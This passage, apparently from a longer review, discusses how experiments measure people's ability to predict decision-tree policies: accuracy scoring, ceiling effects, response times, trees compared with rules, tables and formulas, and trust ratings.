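The score can rise even when prediction doesn't improve. Suppose a participant gets three of the four questions right in both phases, with confidence 0.2 throughout phase 1 and 1 throughout phase 2. Phase 1 gives 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4 and phase 2 gives 1 × (3 − 1) = 2, so the score is 1.6. A participant who improves from two right answers to four but stays at confidence 0.2 scores only 0.8. A third, who gets every answer wrong in both phases but drops from confidence 1 to the minimum of 0.2, scores 3.2. It may well be good for people to become less sure of wrong answers, but that is different from learning to predict the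 car.

Tambwekar and colleagues also counted the correct answers in phase 2, with and without the confidence weights. Trees did significantly better than both text versions on the unweighted count, so their advantage over text doesn't depend on the weighting. In the main results, the if–else programs had a significant advantage over the tidied-up text only on the combined score. That could reflect higher confidence, a lower starting point in phase 1, or a real gain in accuracy. An unweighted before-and-after score would help to tell these apart. Tambwekar and colleagues list one among their measures but don't report it in the main results.

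### When nearly everyone is right

Most people who have understood the instructions can easily trace a short path through a tree. This can produce a ceiling effect, where scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good conditions from better ones. If one tree layout yields 97% accuracy and another 99%, with 200 answers for each, the difference is only six errors versus two. The second layout might be far more comfortable to use, but the accuracy scores would barely reflect that.

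Narayanan and colleagues compared ordinary trees with trees in which some leaves referred the reader to a second policy that participants had memorised. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% across the conditions, with no significant differences, and the researchers give these generally high scores as their reason for analysing response time. The scores were high partly because the researchers excluded the 36 of 87 participants who couldn't pass the practice questions within two attempts, who were the most likely to make mistakes later.

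Still, a real difference in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed because the sample was small, even without a ceiling effect. Each condition had only about 50 answers per type of tree, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way at 85% accuracy. In the condition where the ordinary tree was the smaller of the two, participants scored 83% with it and 72% with the other kind. That gap wasn't significant, although 72% is some way below the maximum.

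The most direct remedy for a ceiling effect is to ask harder questions, using deeper paths or states where a sensible guess fails. Gyevnar and Towers mention two extensions that would also make the task harder, asking people to predict the agent's next several actions or the action it ranks worst. Researchers can also take the tree away before the questions begin, though the task then tests memory as well. Any of these changes can make the task too hard, and if most people score near chance, accuracy again fails to separate the conditions.

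The remaining option is to keep the easy questions and measure response time instead. Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. People who follow that instruction will slow down on a difficult tree instead of making more mistakes, so their response times should reflect its difficulty.

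## What does response time show about reading a tree?

A participant's response time includes reading the question, finding the value for each test, making the comparisons, and looking for the leaf's label on the answer list before clicking. The timer records only the total, so it doesn't show how long the comparisons took.

Response time covers different activities depending on when the timer starts and stops. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, describes an 18-person pilot of an online survey about trees that classify data. Each page first showed only the instructions. Clicking "Start solving" displayed the tree and the input and started the timer, and clicking "Submit answer" stopped it, so reading the instructions didn't count. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), people judged text responses against a user's message history.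 The timer started when the page appeared, so the recorded time included a comprehension check and any time spent reopening the history.

Response time also includes the time people take to enter their answer. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people classified images by clicking one of ten labels. The median times were one to two seconds, and the paper estimates that finding the label and moving the mouse added about a second. An extra second matters less for a tree question that takes 20 seconds, unless the answer needs several clicks. Piltaver and colleagues estimated that each choice from a drop-down menu took 1 to 2.5 seconds, and some of their questions needed six choices.

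### Time and errors along a path

A simple model separates what a participant does once from what they do at every node:

T = a + b·d

A = (1 − e)^d

Here T is the response time, A is the accuracy and d is the number of tests on the path. The time to read the question and answer is a, the time to find one value, make one comparison and move on is b, and the chance of a mistake at any one test is e. The participant must get all d tests right to reach the right leaf, so if mistakes are independent, the probabilities of getting each test right multiply. With e at 2%, accuracy is about 94% for three tests and 82% for ten.

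The pilot survey gives a rough idea of a and b. Average times for its classification questions ranged from 8.6 to 31.4 seconds, and the paths had between one and seven tests. If the quickest question had one test and the slowest had seven, each test added about 3.8 seconds and everything else took about 4.8 seconds. This is a guess, because Piltaver and colleagues don't say which questions were quickest. With these figures rounded to 4 and 5 seconds, the model gives 17 seconds for three tests and 45 for ten.

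Going from three tests to ten would lower accuracy by 12 points, and people would take more than two and a half times as long to answer. A small study would probably detect the change in time more easily than the change in accuracy.

Among other omissions, the model doesn't account for wrong turns that still end at a leaf with the right label. Neither formula includes the size of the tree, so the model predicts that a three-test path takes equally long in a tree with eight leaves and in one with a thousand. A real reader might take longer to find their way around the larger drawing.

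### A survey about animals

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, ran the full survey with 98 questions. The 69 respondents were all researchers, staff or students in computing, and 52 of them finished. The trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves. They sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and molluscs, by features like milk, feathers and number of legs. The researchers chose this data set because everyone knows the subject.

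Four of the six tasks were timed:

| Task | What the respondent did | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Name the class the tree gives to an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
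| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The other two tasks asked for opinions about how comprehensible the trees were.

Before each task, respondents saw a worked example and had to answer a practice question correctly. The researchers added the practice question because people in early trials took much longer on the first question than on later ones. They also rotated the question order within each task using a Latin square, a scheme in which each question appears equally often in each position. They used paired tests, which compare each person's results on two different questions.

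The times for different tasks are harder to compare. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the later ones. The average for the classify task includes the 17 people who stopped after that task. The explain task also required one click for each test on the path, while the other tasks required only one click each. At the rate estimated in the pilot, the clicks alone would take 3 to 7.5 seconds for a path with three tests.

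#### Question depth

The survey's main finding is that questions usually took longer to answer and seemed harder as question depth increased. Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf a participant must reach to answer, which for a classification question is the length of the path. Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons in which question depth increased by one step while the numbers of leaves and of branches at each test stayed the same. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of them, and respondents rated it significantly harder in 16. Depth had no effect on accuracy in this task.

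Longer paths may still cause extra mistakes. If the chance of a mistake at each test were 0.5%, 69 people would give on average about 0.3 wrong answers on a one-test question and 2.4 on a seven-test question, a difference far too small to detect. At 2% per test, they would give about nine wrong answers on the seven-test question, which doesn't fit such high accuracy. These respondents were evidently careful readers, and most had at least some training with trees.

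People may have answered the short questions quickly partly because the animals were familiar and the answers obvious. In the basic seven-leaf tree, the first test is whether the animal produces milk, and a "yes" leads straight to "mammal". Birds take two tests and fish three, while reptiles, amphibians, insects and molluscs take five. Someone who sees "milk: yes" and "hair: yes" can answer "mammal" without looking at the tree, but telling a reptile from an amphibian takes more thought.

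#### Leaves, branches and experience

More leaves also slowed people down, but only on non-trivial questions, and less consistently than greater depth did. This fits the idea that people mostly follow one path and ignore the rest. In the validate and discover tasks, which require looking at more of the tree, the number of leaves mattered almost as much as depth.

The number of branches at each test did not affect response times for trivial questions, but people took longer to answer harder questions when tests had more branches. The reason is hard to identify because the researchers created three-way and four-way tests by combining features. For example, one test sorted animals into aquatic with fins, aquatic without fins and terrestrial. Combining features leaves the reader with fewer tests to do, but each involves more than one fact.

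In the validate task, adding a negation to a statement slowed people down and lowered their accuracy more than changes in the tree's depth, leaves or branches did. A slow answer can therefore reflect the wording of the question as well as the tree.

Data-mining experts took a median of 13 seconds on the classify task and got 99% right. Students took about two seconds longer and made about three times as many mistakes. The accuracy gap was wider in the explain task, where experts got 96% right and students 83%, but the two groups did equally well in the validate task. Testing only students may therefore make some uses of a tree look harder than they are for experienced users.

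The survey collected only opinions about layout and names. Respondents compared two versions of a tree on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one version was much more comprehensible. Meaningful names for features and classes scored 1.54 over meaningless ones. A layout with the shallow branches on the left scored only 0.56 over a random one, and almost half the respondents saw no difference. It is unknown whether either change would save time. Meaningful names might speed people up by letting them guess.

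### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people about aliens to keep them from relying on what they already knew. Participants saw a decision set, a list of if–then rules giving the foods an alien liked or the medicines that would treat it. They either worked out a valid recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was right.

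The researchers ran six experiments, each with 150 people from Mechanical Turk. They varied the number and length of the rules, how often the relevant features appeared, and the number of "cognitive chunks", which are intermediate concepts built from several features. A chunk could have its own name and definition, or the researchers could write it out in full inside the rule. The estimated effects on response time were:

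| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each rule's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of defined separately | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant features | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Both effects of intermediate concepts were significant in both versions. Repetition had no significant effect in either version. For the number of rules and output items, the printed p-values remain significant after correction for multiple tests only in the medicine version, although the paper's text reports this for the food version.

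In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, a longer report on the same experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain that participants had to use every concept to get the answer. Each concept therefore added a step, whereas people could often skip an extra rule after a glance. Similarly, one more test on the path a reader follows through a tree probably adds more time than one more leaf elsewhere.

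Separate definitions added 8 to 13 seconds, although the researchers had expected them to save time. People may have been slower because they had to look in two places. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reported a similar increase of 12 to 15 seconds in an earlier round of experiments. Replacing several tests in a tree with one named concept might therefore make the tree slower to read, at least until readers know the concept.

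None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which prioritized accuracy over speed. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* similarly reports that, among 22 clinicians using a diagnostic system, explanation format was associated with completion time but had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

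### Trading accuracy for speed

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* gives the example of two people, aged 22 and 73, who decide whether strings of letters are real words. The younger one is much faster, but the older one is right slightly more often. We can't tell from the averages alone whether the younger person is better at the task, or whether the older one is more cautious or just slower at pressing buttons.

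If people read one tree in 15 seconds with 90% accuracy and another in 20 seconds with 96%, it isn't clear which tree is easier to read. The comparison is simpler when one group is both faster and more accurate, as the experts were on the classify task.

Hurrying should reduce accuracy most on long paths. If it raises the chance of a mistake at each test from 2% to 5%, accuracy falls from 94% to 86% on a path with three tests, and from 82% to 60% on a path with ten. Lage and colleagues found in their pilots that time limits greatly reduced accuracy, because people guessed rather than run out of time. They expected that a time limit would turn the differences they had found in response time into differences in accuracy.

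*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. In an experiment with a simulated military checkpoint, 186 people classified approaching vehicles as hostile or not. Each vehicle took about 17 seconds to arrive, or about 28 if it slowed down. Some participants had learned a tree that always went through three tests. Others had learned a shorter tree that used the same tests and gave the same answers but stopped as soon as the answer was settled. The remaining participants had learned a table. People made mistakes on 12.6% of vehicles with the full tree and 10.1% with the shorter one.

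The shorter tree needs one test for half of the eight possible combinations of facts, two for a quarter and three for the remaining quarter. If each combination came up equally often and mistakes depended only on the number of tests, an error rate of 12.6% on the full tree would imply about 7.5% on the shorter one. The actual advantage was smaller, perhaps because some mistakes, such as misjudging how many people were in the vehicle, had little to do with the length of the path.

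Experimenters influence the trade-off between speed and accuracy even when they set no time limit. After each task, Piltaver and colleagues showed respondents how they compared with the best, average and worst performers, and respondents said in interviews that this turned the survey into a competition. On Mechanical Turk, a fixed fee means that people who finish sooner earn more per hour. Lage and colleagues warn that this may be why participants' ratings of difficulty followed their response times.

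In the pilot of the animal survey, response times also correlated with difficulty ratings, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.96 depending on the task. But the label for the lowest difficulty rating was "I answered without any problems in less than 5 seconds". Respondents were partly rating their own speed, so some of the correlation came from the wording of the scale.

### Long pauses and uneven times

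Response times have a long tail on the slow side because they can't fall below zero but can become very long if a participant takes a break. This tail pulls the mean upwards. In one condition of *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, the mean was 72.4 seconds and the median was 51.4.

If five people take 10, 12, 14, 16 and 98 seconds to answer, their mean time is 30 seconds, which isn't close to any of their times. The median is 14 seconds and would stay the same even if the slowest person had taken an hour. Piltaver and colleagues used medians and quartiles for this reason, along with a paired test based on ranks.

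Another solution is to analyse the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of very long times without discarding any values. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* did this with nearly four million response times. An effect on the log scale corresponds to a ratio of times. For instance, Keller and colleagues found that people who learned the full tree looked at feedback for 1.21 times as long as those who learned the shorter one.

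Ratios can mislead when the question is how much time each test adds. In the simple model, each test adds four seconds, however long the path. On the log scale, which shows proportional change, the fourth test increases response time by 24%, but the tenth increases it by only 10%. A researcher who looked only at the logs might conclude that later tests are easier, even though each adds the same amount of time.

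Participants with very long response times may not have been working on the task. Lage and colleagues excluded six people who took more than five minutes on one question, and *Humans, Machine Learning, and Language Models in Union* (2025) excluded anyone who took 100 minutes or more on the whole survey. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) instead capped each time at 60 seconds in one of its analyses. A cap that low would be risky for deep trees, because some people may need more than a minute to trace the path.

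Confusion about the interface, rather than distraction, can explain some unusual times. In Keller and colleagues' experiment, 36 people never shortened the time they spent on the feedback screens, apparently because they hadn't realised they could click to continue. The researchers left them out of that analysis.

Lage and colleagues also used response times only from people who had answered correctly. This removes quick wrong guesses, but it can make a hard tree look easier. If only the best readers get a question right, its average time leaves out the weaker readers who are included in the average for an easy question.

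### What does a fast answer mean?

A participant may answer quickly because the tree is easy to read, because they are guessing, or because they are relying on habit. Accuracy helps identify guessing. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, people used explanations to identify a game-playing agent's goal. With one type of explanation, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, as one would expect if some people gave up and guessed. With another, the times were about the same. Across participants, total time and accuracy had a correlation of 0.325, so time was only a weak predictor of accuracy.

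Answering from habit is harder to detect because the answer is often right. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that clinicians who saw a tool's explanation took a median of 38 seconds when they agreed with its recommendation and 84 seconds when they didn't. The paper attributes the quicker decisions to over-reliance, meaning that clinicians accepted the recommendation too readily. The equivalent in a prediction task is always answering "keep lane" for the simulated car. But the clinicians may also have agreed quickly because those cases were straightforward.

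Comparing response times across path lengths can help show whether participants trace the tree. Someone who traces the path should take longer when it has more tests, while someone who guesses or relies on habit has no reason to. A participant who gives the tree to a chatbot might also take about the same time for every question. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that participants in one set of experiments took 27.6 seconds on average after a complex dialogue and 15.0 seconds after a simple one. It argues that they did their own work, because the times would have been closer if a language model had been answering.

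But people who have learned the tree may also stop slowing down on longer paths. After enough practice with the LunarLander tree, a participant might recognise at once that it fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast. Researchers can distinguish this knowledge from habit by including questions where a sensible guess is wrong. Both groups will answer these quickly, but only people who know the tree will answer correctly.

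## Are trees easier to predict than rules, tables or formulas?

Most people can trace a short path through a decision tree, but another format might be as easy to read, or easier. Researchers can usually rewrite a tree as a table or a set of if–then rules, and sometimes as a formula that adds up weighted features. Experiments comparing these formats have differed on which works best, partly because the tasks differed and partly because the models differed in more than their format.

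### The same policy in four formats

Suppose a simulated car keeps its lane unless there is another car close ahead. When there is, it moves left if the left lane is free and brakes if it isn't. As a tree, this policy has two tests and three leaves. As rules, it is three short sentences. As a decision table, it looks like this:

| Car close ahead? | No | Yes | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane free? | Either | Yes | No |
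| Action | Keep lane | Move left | Brake |

The reader of a decision table starts at the top row, rules out the columns that don't match the state, and moves down until one column is left. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues describe this method in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* and explain how a table with its columns in order contains a tree. In the driving table, the top row separates "no" from "yes", and the next row divides only the "yes" columns, as the tree's branches would.

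For the formula, let c be 1 if there is a car close ahead and f be 1 if the left lane is free, and 0 otherwise. The car takes the action with the highest score:

- keep lane: 0
- move left: c + f − 1.5
- brake: c − f − 0.5

This gives the same action as the tree in all four possible situations, but few people would guess from the numbers that the car brakes when it is boxed in.

An experiment with these four versions would be a fair test of format, because every participant who reads their version correctly gives the same answers. It is harder to set up such a test for more complicated policies, because rewriting a model in another format can greatly change its size. Here are two invented yes-or-no policies that use simple facts about the state:

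| Policy | As a tree | As unordered rules | As one weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if A and B are true, or if C and D are true | 6 tests, 7 leaves | 2 rules with 2 conditions each | Impossible |
| "Yes" if at least three of five facts are true | 19 tests, 20 leaves | 10 rules with 3 conditions each | 5 terms |

The tree for the A–B–C–D policy has to test C and D in two places, once for when A is false and once for when A is true but B is false. No single weighted sum can express this policy. The answer is "yes" when only A and B are true or only C and D are true, but "no" when only A and C are true or only B and D are true. The two "yes" cases together include each true fact once, and so do the two "no" cases, so both pairs have the same total score. The two "yes" scores therefore can't both be above a threshold while the two "no" scores are both below it.

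An experiment that compares trees with formulas may not be able to keep both the policy and the model size the same, because a policy that fits in a short formula may need a large tree. Size is also hard to compare, since there is no obvious number of tests in a tree that equals one term in a sum.

### Tables, rules and trees

In the best-known comparison of trees with tables, tables did better than both trees and rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) gave business students decision tables, trees with two branches at each test, and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules test one feature at a time, as in "income is above 30,000 and there are no debts". Oblique rules compare a weighted combination of features with a threshold, so using them takes arithmetic. The students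 did three kinds of task, and the researchers measured their accuracy, response time and confidence.

If an ordered table contains a tree, much of the table's advantage must come from its layout. A table puts every answer to the same question in one row, while a tree may repeat the question in several places. But familiarity could also explain the result, since business students have probably read far more tables than decision trees.

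*RuleMatrix* (2018) notes that other studies have contradicted this ranking, and that earlier studies presented rules only as plain text. Comparing a drawing of a tree with plain text tests the drawing as well as the tree, and better typography might have improved the results for rules.

Two experiments on rule layout tried to separate these effects. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) and *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) compared ordinary rules with versions that lined up each feature in the same position, so that readers could scan for it. The researchers predicted that alignment would make people faster without substantially affecting accuracy, and that people would be most confident with the ordinary version because they were used to it. A rule set with aligned features looks much like a table, so how quickly readers can find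 the feature they need may matter more than what the format is called.

The effect of familiarity can change over time. Halverson (1993), in *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, had 30 undergraduates write rules and tables for expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge. After four weeks, their tables covered the possible cases more consistently than their rules. After eight weeks, their rules were significantly more complete and correct than their tables, but they still preferred tables. The students were writing models, which is a different skill from reading them, but a single session with beginners could easily miss a similar reversal. Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues (1992), in *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree*, argued that such comparisons should consider the reader's ability, background and way of thinking.

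Some rule formats are also harder to use than others. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 undergraduates who had passed a screening question made predictions using rules from five machine-learning methods. They were least accurate with the only method that connected its rules with "else-if". The paper suggests that the ordering made this format harder. A reader who spots a matching rule halfway down an else-if list must still check that no earlier rule applies. Readers are less likely to skip these checks in a tree, because they can reach a leaf only through the tests above it.

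In the same experiment, students took less than half as long with the paper's own method as with two of the older ones. They may have been faster because they had less to read. Each method had learned its own rules from the data, and the paper's method favoured small models and could fit several conditions into one compact rule.

### A tree against a simplified network

In the cart-pole experiment by Silva and colleagues, participants rated the tree and the decision list significantly higher than the simplified neural network, and answered the five questions for each of them significantly faster than those for the network. The test statistic for the overall difference in times was 26. The maximum for 15 people and three models is 30, which requires everyone's times to fall in the same order, so the pattern must have been similar for most participants.

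Compared with the network, the tree had the larger lead in ratings (t = 6.02, against 4.24 for the list), and the list had the larger lead in response time (z = −5.23, against −4.07 for the tree). The paper doesn't report a test of the tree against the list, so it doesn't show which is easier to predict.

Silva and colleagues also don't report how many predictions were right, in either the main text or the appendix. They tested their hypothesis about interpretability with ratings of statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. Participants could agree with that statement and still misread the tree. Without accuracy scores, readers also can't rule out that some of the fast answers were careless.

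The network was simpler than a typical neural network. For cart pole, the best-performing network had no hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages between input and output. The version that the researchers first meant to show participants also had no activation functions, which let a network do more than add up weighted inputs. Such a network only calculates a weighted sum as the score for each action, so the study in effect compared a tree and a list with a formula.

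To simplify the network, Silva and colleagues binarised its weights, replacing the decimals with much simpler values. This can change what the network does. In an invented example, the agent pushes right when

0.11x + 0.48v + 1.92θ + 0.87ω

is positive and left otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. If x = 0.5, v = −0.4, θ = 0.03 and ω = −0.2, the sum is about −0.25 and the agent pushes left. If the researcher keeps only the largest weight and sets it to 1, the sum is 0.03 and the agent pushes right.

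The simplified network is quicker to work out than the original, so the tree would probably have had an even larger lead in time over the original. Participants saw the original after the questionnaire and consistently said they would have given up on it. But the simplified network may also have been bad at balancing the pole. The tree and the list were working policies from the paper's experiments, whereas nobody had trained the simplified network with its new weights. Participants might have rated it low more because its actions made no sense than because of its format.

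The tree and the list weren't the same policy either. On average, the tree earned a reward of 499.5 and the list 414.4, compared with 500 for the original network. A participant who thought about how to balance a pole might have found the tree's actions easier to guess just because those actions balanced it better.

### Trees with formulas in their leaves

Paleja and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies as trees whose leaves contain short formulas for continuous quantities such as a steering angle. A reader who traces the path correctly still has to do the arithmetic. The answer is a number, so the experimenter must also decide how close a prediction has to be to count as correct.

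Paleja and colleagues warned that people might find such outputs hard to interpret. They weren't sure how interpretability depends on the tree's depth and the number of features in each leaf's formula. A shallower tree may need longer formulas than a deeper one, so neither is obviously easier to read. They left a complete user study for later work.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes a study with 34 participants that compared a decision tree, a paragraph of text and a neural network. Each question showed a model and an input. The researchers predicted that people would be faster and more accurate with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and would rate them as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. If the paragraph described the same policy as the tree, comparing the two would also show the effect of format.

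The researchers also predicted that people would improve more with practice on the tree than on the network. Halverson's results make this worth testing, since the best format for a beginner may not be the best one a month later.

### "Rules or Weights?"

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared trees and formulas in a much larger experiment, with 340 online participants. They note that earlier comparisons of rules with weighted features had conflicting results. One reason may be that the better format depends on the data and the task, as it did in their experiment.

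The researchers trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Each used at most six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content or a mushroom's height. The researchers renamed the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" to limit the effect of prior knowledge. They imitated each network with a tree and with a formula that multiplies each attribute by a factor, adds up the results and outputs Type 2 if the total is positive.

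Each participant worked with one data set and saw either the tree, the formula, or a random choice between them on each question. Half the conditions used small models (trees of depth two or formulas with three factors), and the other half used larger ones (trees of depth three or formulas with six factors).

Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the tree or formula in view and sometimes without it. They saw the network's answer after each prediction. In another 40 cases, they tried to reverse the network's output by changing one attribute as little as possible, and received no feedback.

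#### The results

Rawshan and colleagues report differences between groups only where p was below 0.005. Three of these differences were between the tree and the formula:

| Task | Data | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict with the model in view | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict without the model in view | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the network's output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

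People made better predictions about mushrooms when they could see the tree than when they could see the formula. The paper reports no such difference for wine when the model was in view. The formula led to better predictions about wine only when participants worked from memory.

Hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the formula did not significantly change accuracy, probably because people can forget its exact numbers but still remember that high alcohol counts towards Type 2. To use a tree from memory, they have to recall the attribute, the threshold and the next branch at every step.

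Participants who answered questions without the model also saw the tree or formula on other questions and got feedback throughout. Their "without the model" scores therefore measure what they remembered or learned, not how people would do if they had never seen an explanation. The drop in scores when the tree is removed shows how much being able to look at it helped.

Different formats may have worked better on the wine and mushroom data for the same reason as with the two invented policies above. The mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, which a tree can represent more naturally than a weighted sum. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, with two fewer leaves, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from any effect of tree size.

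#### What the accuracy scores include

Unlike most tree experiments, this one scored answers against the original network. The researchers chose cases so that the tree and the formula each agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a participant who followed the tree perfectly would score 90%.

With two possible answers, a participant who misreads the tree will still be right whenever the tree itself is wrong. If r is the share of cases in which the participant gives the tree's answer, and mistakes are equally common whether or not the tree is right, then

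A = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r).

An accuracy of 78.7% gives an r of about 86%, and 74.8% gives about 81%. These figures are well below the 97.6% in the animal survey by Piltaver and colleagues, although the trees in the wine and mushroom study had at most three levels. A computing background and a familiar subject probably helped the animal survey's respondents. Some participants in the wine and mushroom study may also have deliberately answered differently from the tree, since they had learned in the tutorial that the tree didn't always match the network.

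Model size had no significant effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the larger trees had only one more level. If people had a 5% chance of error at each test in the tree, the extra level would reduce the share of cases they read correctly from about 90% to 86%, which would lower their score against the network by less than four points. With about 28 people in each combination of format, size and data set, a difference that small would be hard to detect.

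Scoring against the network had an even greater effect when participants tried to change the output. Suppose a tree separates wines at an alcohol content of 11% and a participant lowers a wine's alcohol from 11.4% to 10.9%. This may change the tree's output but not the network's, because the network's output doesn't necessarily change at exactly the same point. People who had seen the tree made smaller changes than the others, probably because they remembered the thresholds. In simulations of people making such small changes with the wine tree in view, the change reversed the tree's output in 61.3% of cases but the network's in only 33.2%. The 26.8% in the table may therefore reflect the tree's fidelity as much as how well people read it.

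#### How people worked out their answers

In an earlier study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud to find out how people reason with each format. With the tree, the students started at the root and compared one attribute at a time. One described going from alcohol above 11 to vinegar below 0.56 and then sulphate above 0.5, which led to Type 2. Another, working from memory, compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

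With the formula, some students did rough arithmetic and ignored the small terms. Others skipped the multiplication and judged from the bars showing each attribute's value. They remembered only which attributes counted towards each type and used feedback to adjust their sense of how much each one mattered.

To change a tree's output, some students moved the root's attribute across its threshold. This is easy to remember, but it leads to another part of the tree, where the leaf may have the same label. Others changed the attribute in the last test before the leaf, which usually works because the neighbouring leaf tends to have the opposite label. With a formula, students could calculate the change they needed. One divided a total of about 290 by the factor for height, 90, got a little over three, and decided to lower the height by four. Others estimated the change. With either format, some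 students repeated an earlier change, even though it might not suit the new case.

The 340 participants didn't explain their reasoning, so the researchers inferred their strategies by fitting a cognitive model to their answers. By the model's estimate, participants who had seen a tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of their attempts to change an output. The model also suggests that people who saw both a tree and a formula preferred to trace the tree because it was quicker, taking an estimated 9.1 seconds for wine, compared with 11.1 seconds for judging the formula by feel. The paper gives no measured response times, so these model estimates can't confirm that people read the tree faster.

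#### How fair was the comparison?

Rawshan and colleagues dealt with several of the problems in earlier studies. Their tree and formula imitated the same network equally well, and participants had to pass screening questions about both, so the screening probably didn't favour either format. Because another 300 people failed the screening, the results describe roughly the better-scoring half of those who tried.

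The tree and the formula were still different functions. Each disagreed with the network in 10% of cases, and unless those were the same cases, the two also disagreed with each other. A tree of depth three also may not count as equal in size to a formula with six factors, since a path through the tree uses at most three attributes. The layouts differed too, with the tree drawn as a flowchart and the formula set out in a table.

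### Task and size

When people can see the model, a small tree seems to be at least as easy to predict as a formula. The tree was clearly easier for the mushroom data, and the response times and ratings for cart pole also favored it. There is much less evidence that trees are easier than tables or well-presented rules. Students in the study by Huysmans and colleagues did best with tables, and the decision list for cart pole was about as successful as the tree. Tambwekar and colleagues found an advantage for trees over text, but if–else programs came closer to matching the trees.

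The ranking can reverse when the task changes, as it did for wine when participants had to remember the model or alter the network's output. A formula reduced to a few memorable tendencies might therefore work better for users who learn a policy and then work without consulting it, such as drivers who need to anticipate a car's behaviour.

Most of these experiments used small models, and the effort of reading a model grows differently in each format. In a balanced tree with four leaves, reaching any leaf takes two tests. A decision list with four equally common outcomes and one test per rule takes 2.25 tests on average. With 16 outcomes, the tree takes four tests and the list about 8.4. But if each rule settles half of the remaining cases, the list averages about two tests however long it gets.

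For formulas, the number of attributes matters more. In Rawshan and colleagues' cognitive model, people need about one second to read a value and two for a mental calculation. A weighted sum of six attributes takes 12 readings, six multiplications and five additions, or 34 seconds. In the pilot of the animal survey, each test in a tree added very roughly four seconds, so eight tests would take almost as long as the sum. By this estimate, the depth-three trees should take much less time than the sum, and a path with ten tests should take more.

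The formula stays the same length however complicated the network is, but it may imitate a complicated network badly. A tree can grow to match the network more closely. A comparison of the two at 90% fidelity therefore may not hold at 99%, where the tree could need many more levels and a formula with the same six attributes might not reach that fidelity.

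## What does a trust rating measure?

A person may predict a decision tree's actions perfectly and still not want it to drive their car, so many of the experiments described so far also collect ratings of trust or something close to it. What these ratings show depends on how the questions are worded and what participants can compare the tree with.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Both differ from the machine's reliability, which for a decision tree could be the share of states in which it chooses a good action.

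A trust rating is only a partial guide to whether someone will rely on a tree. Lee and See use a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Operators may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it.

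People can rely on a machine too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

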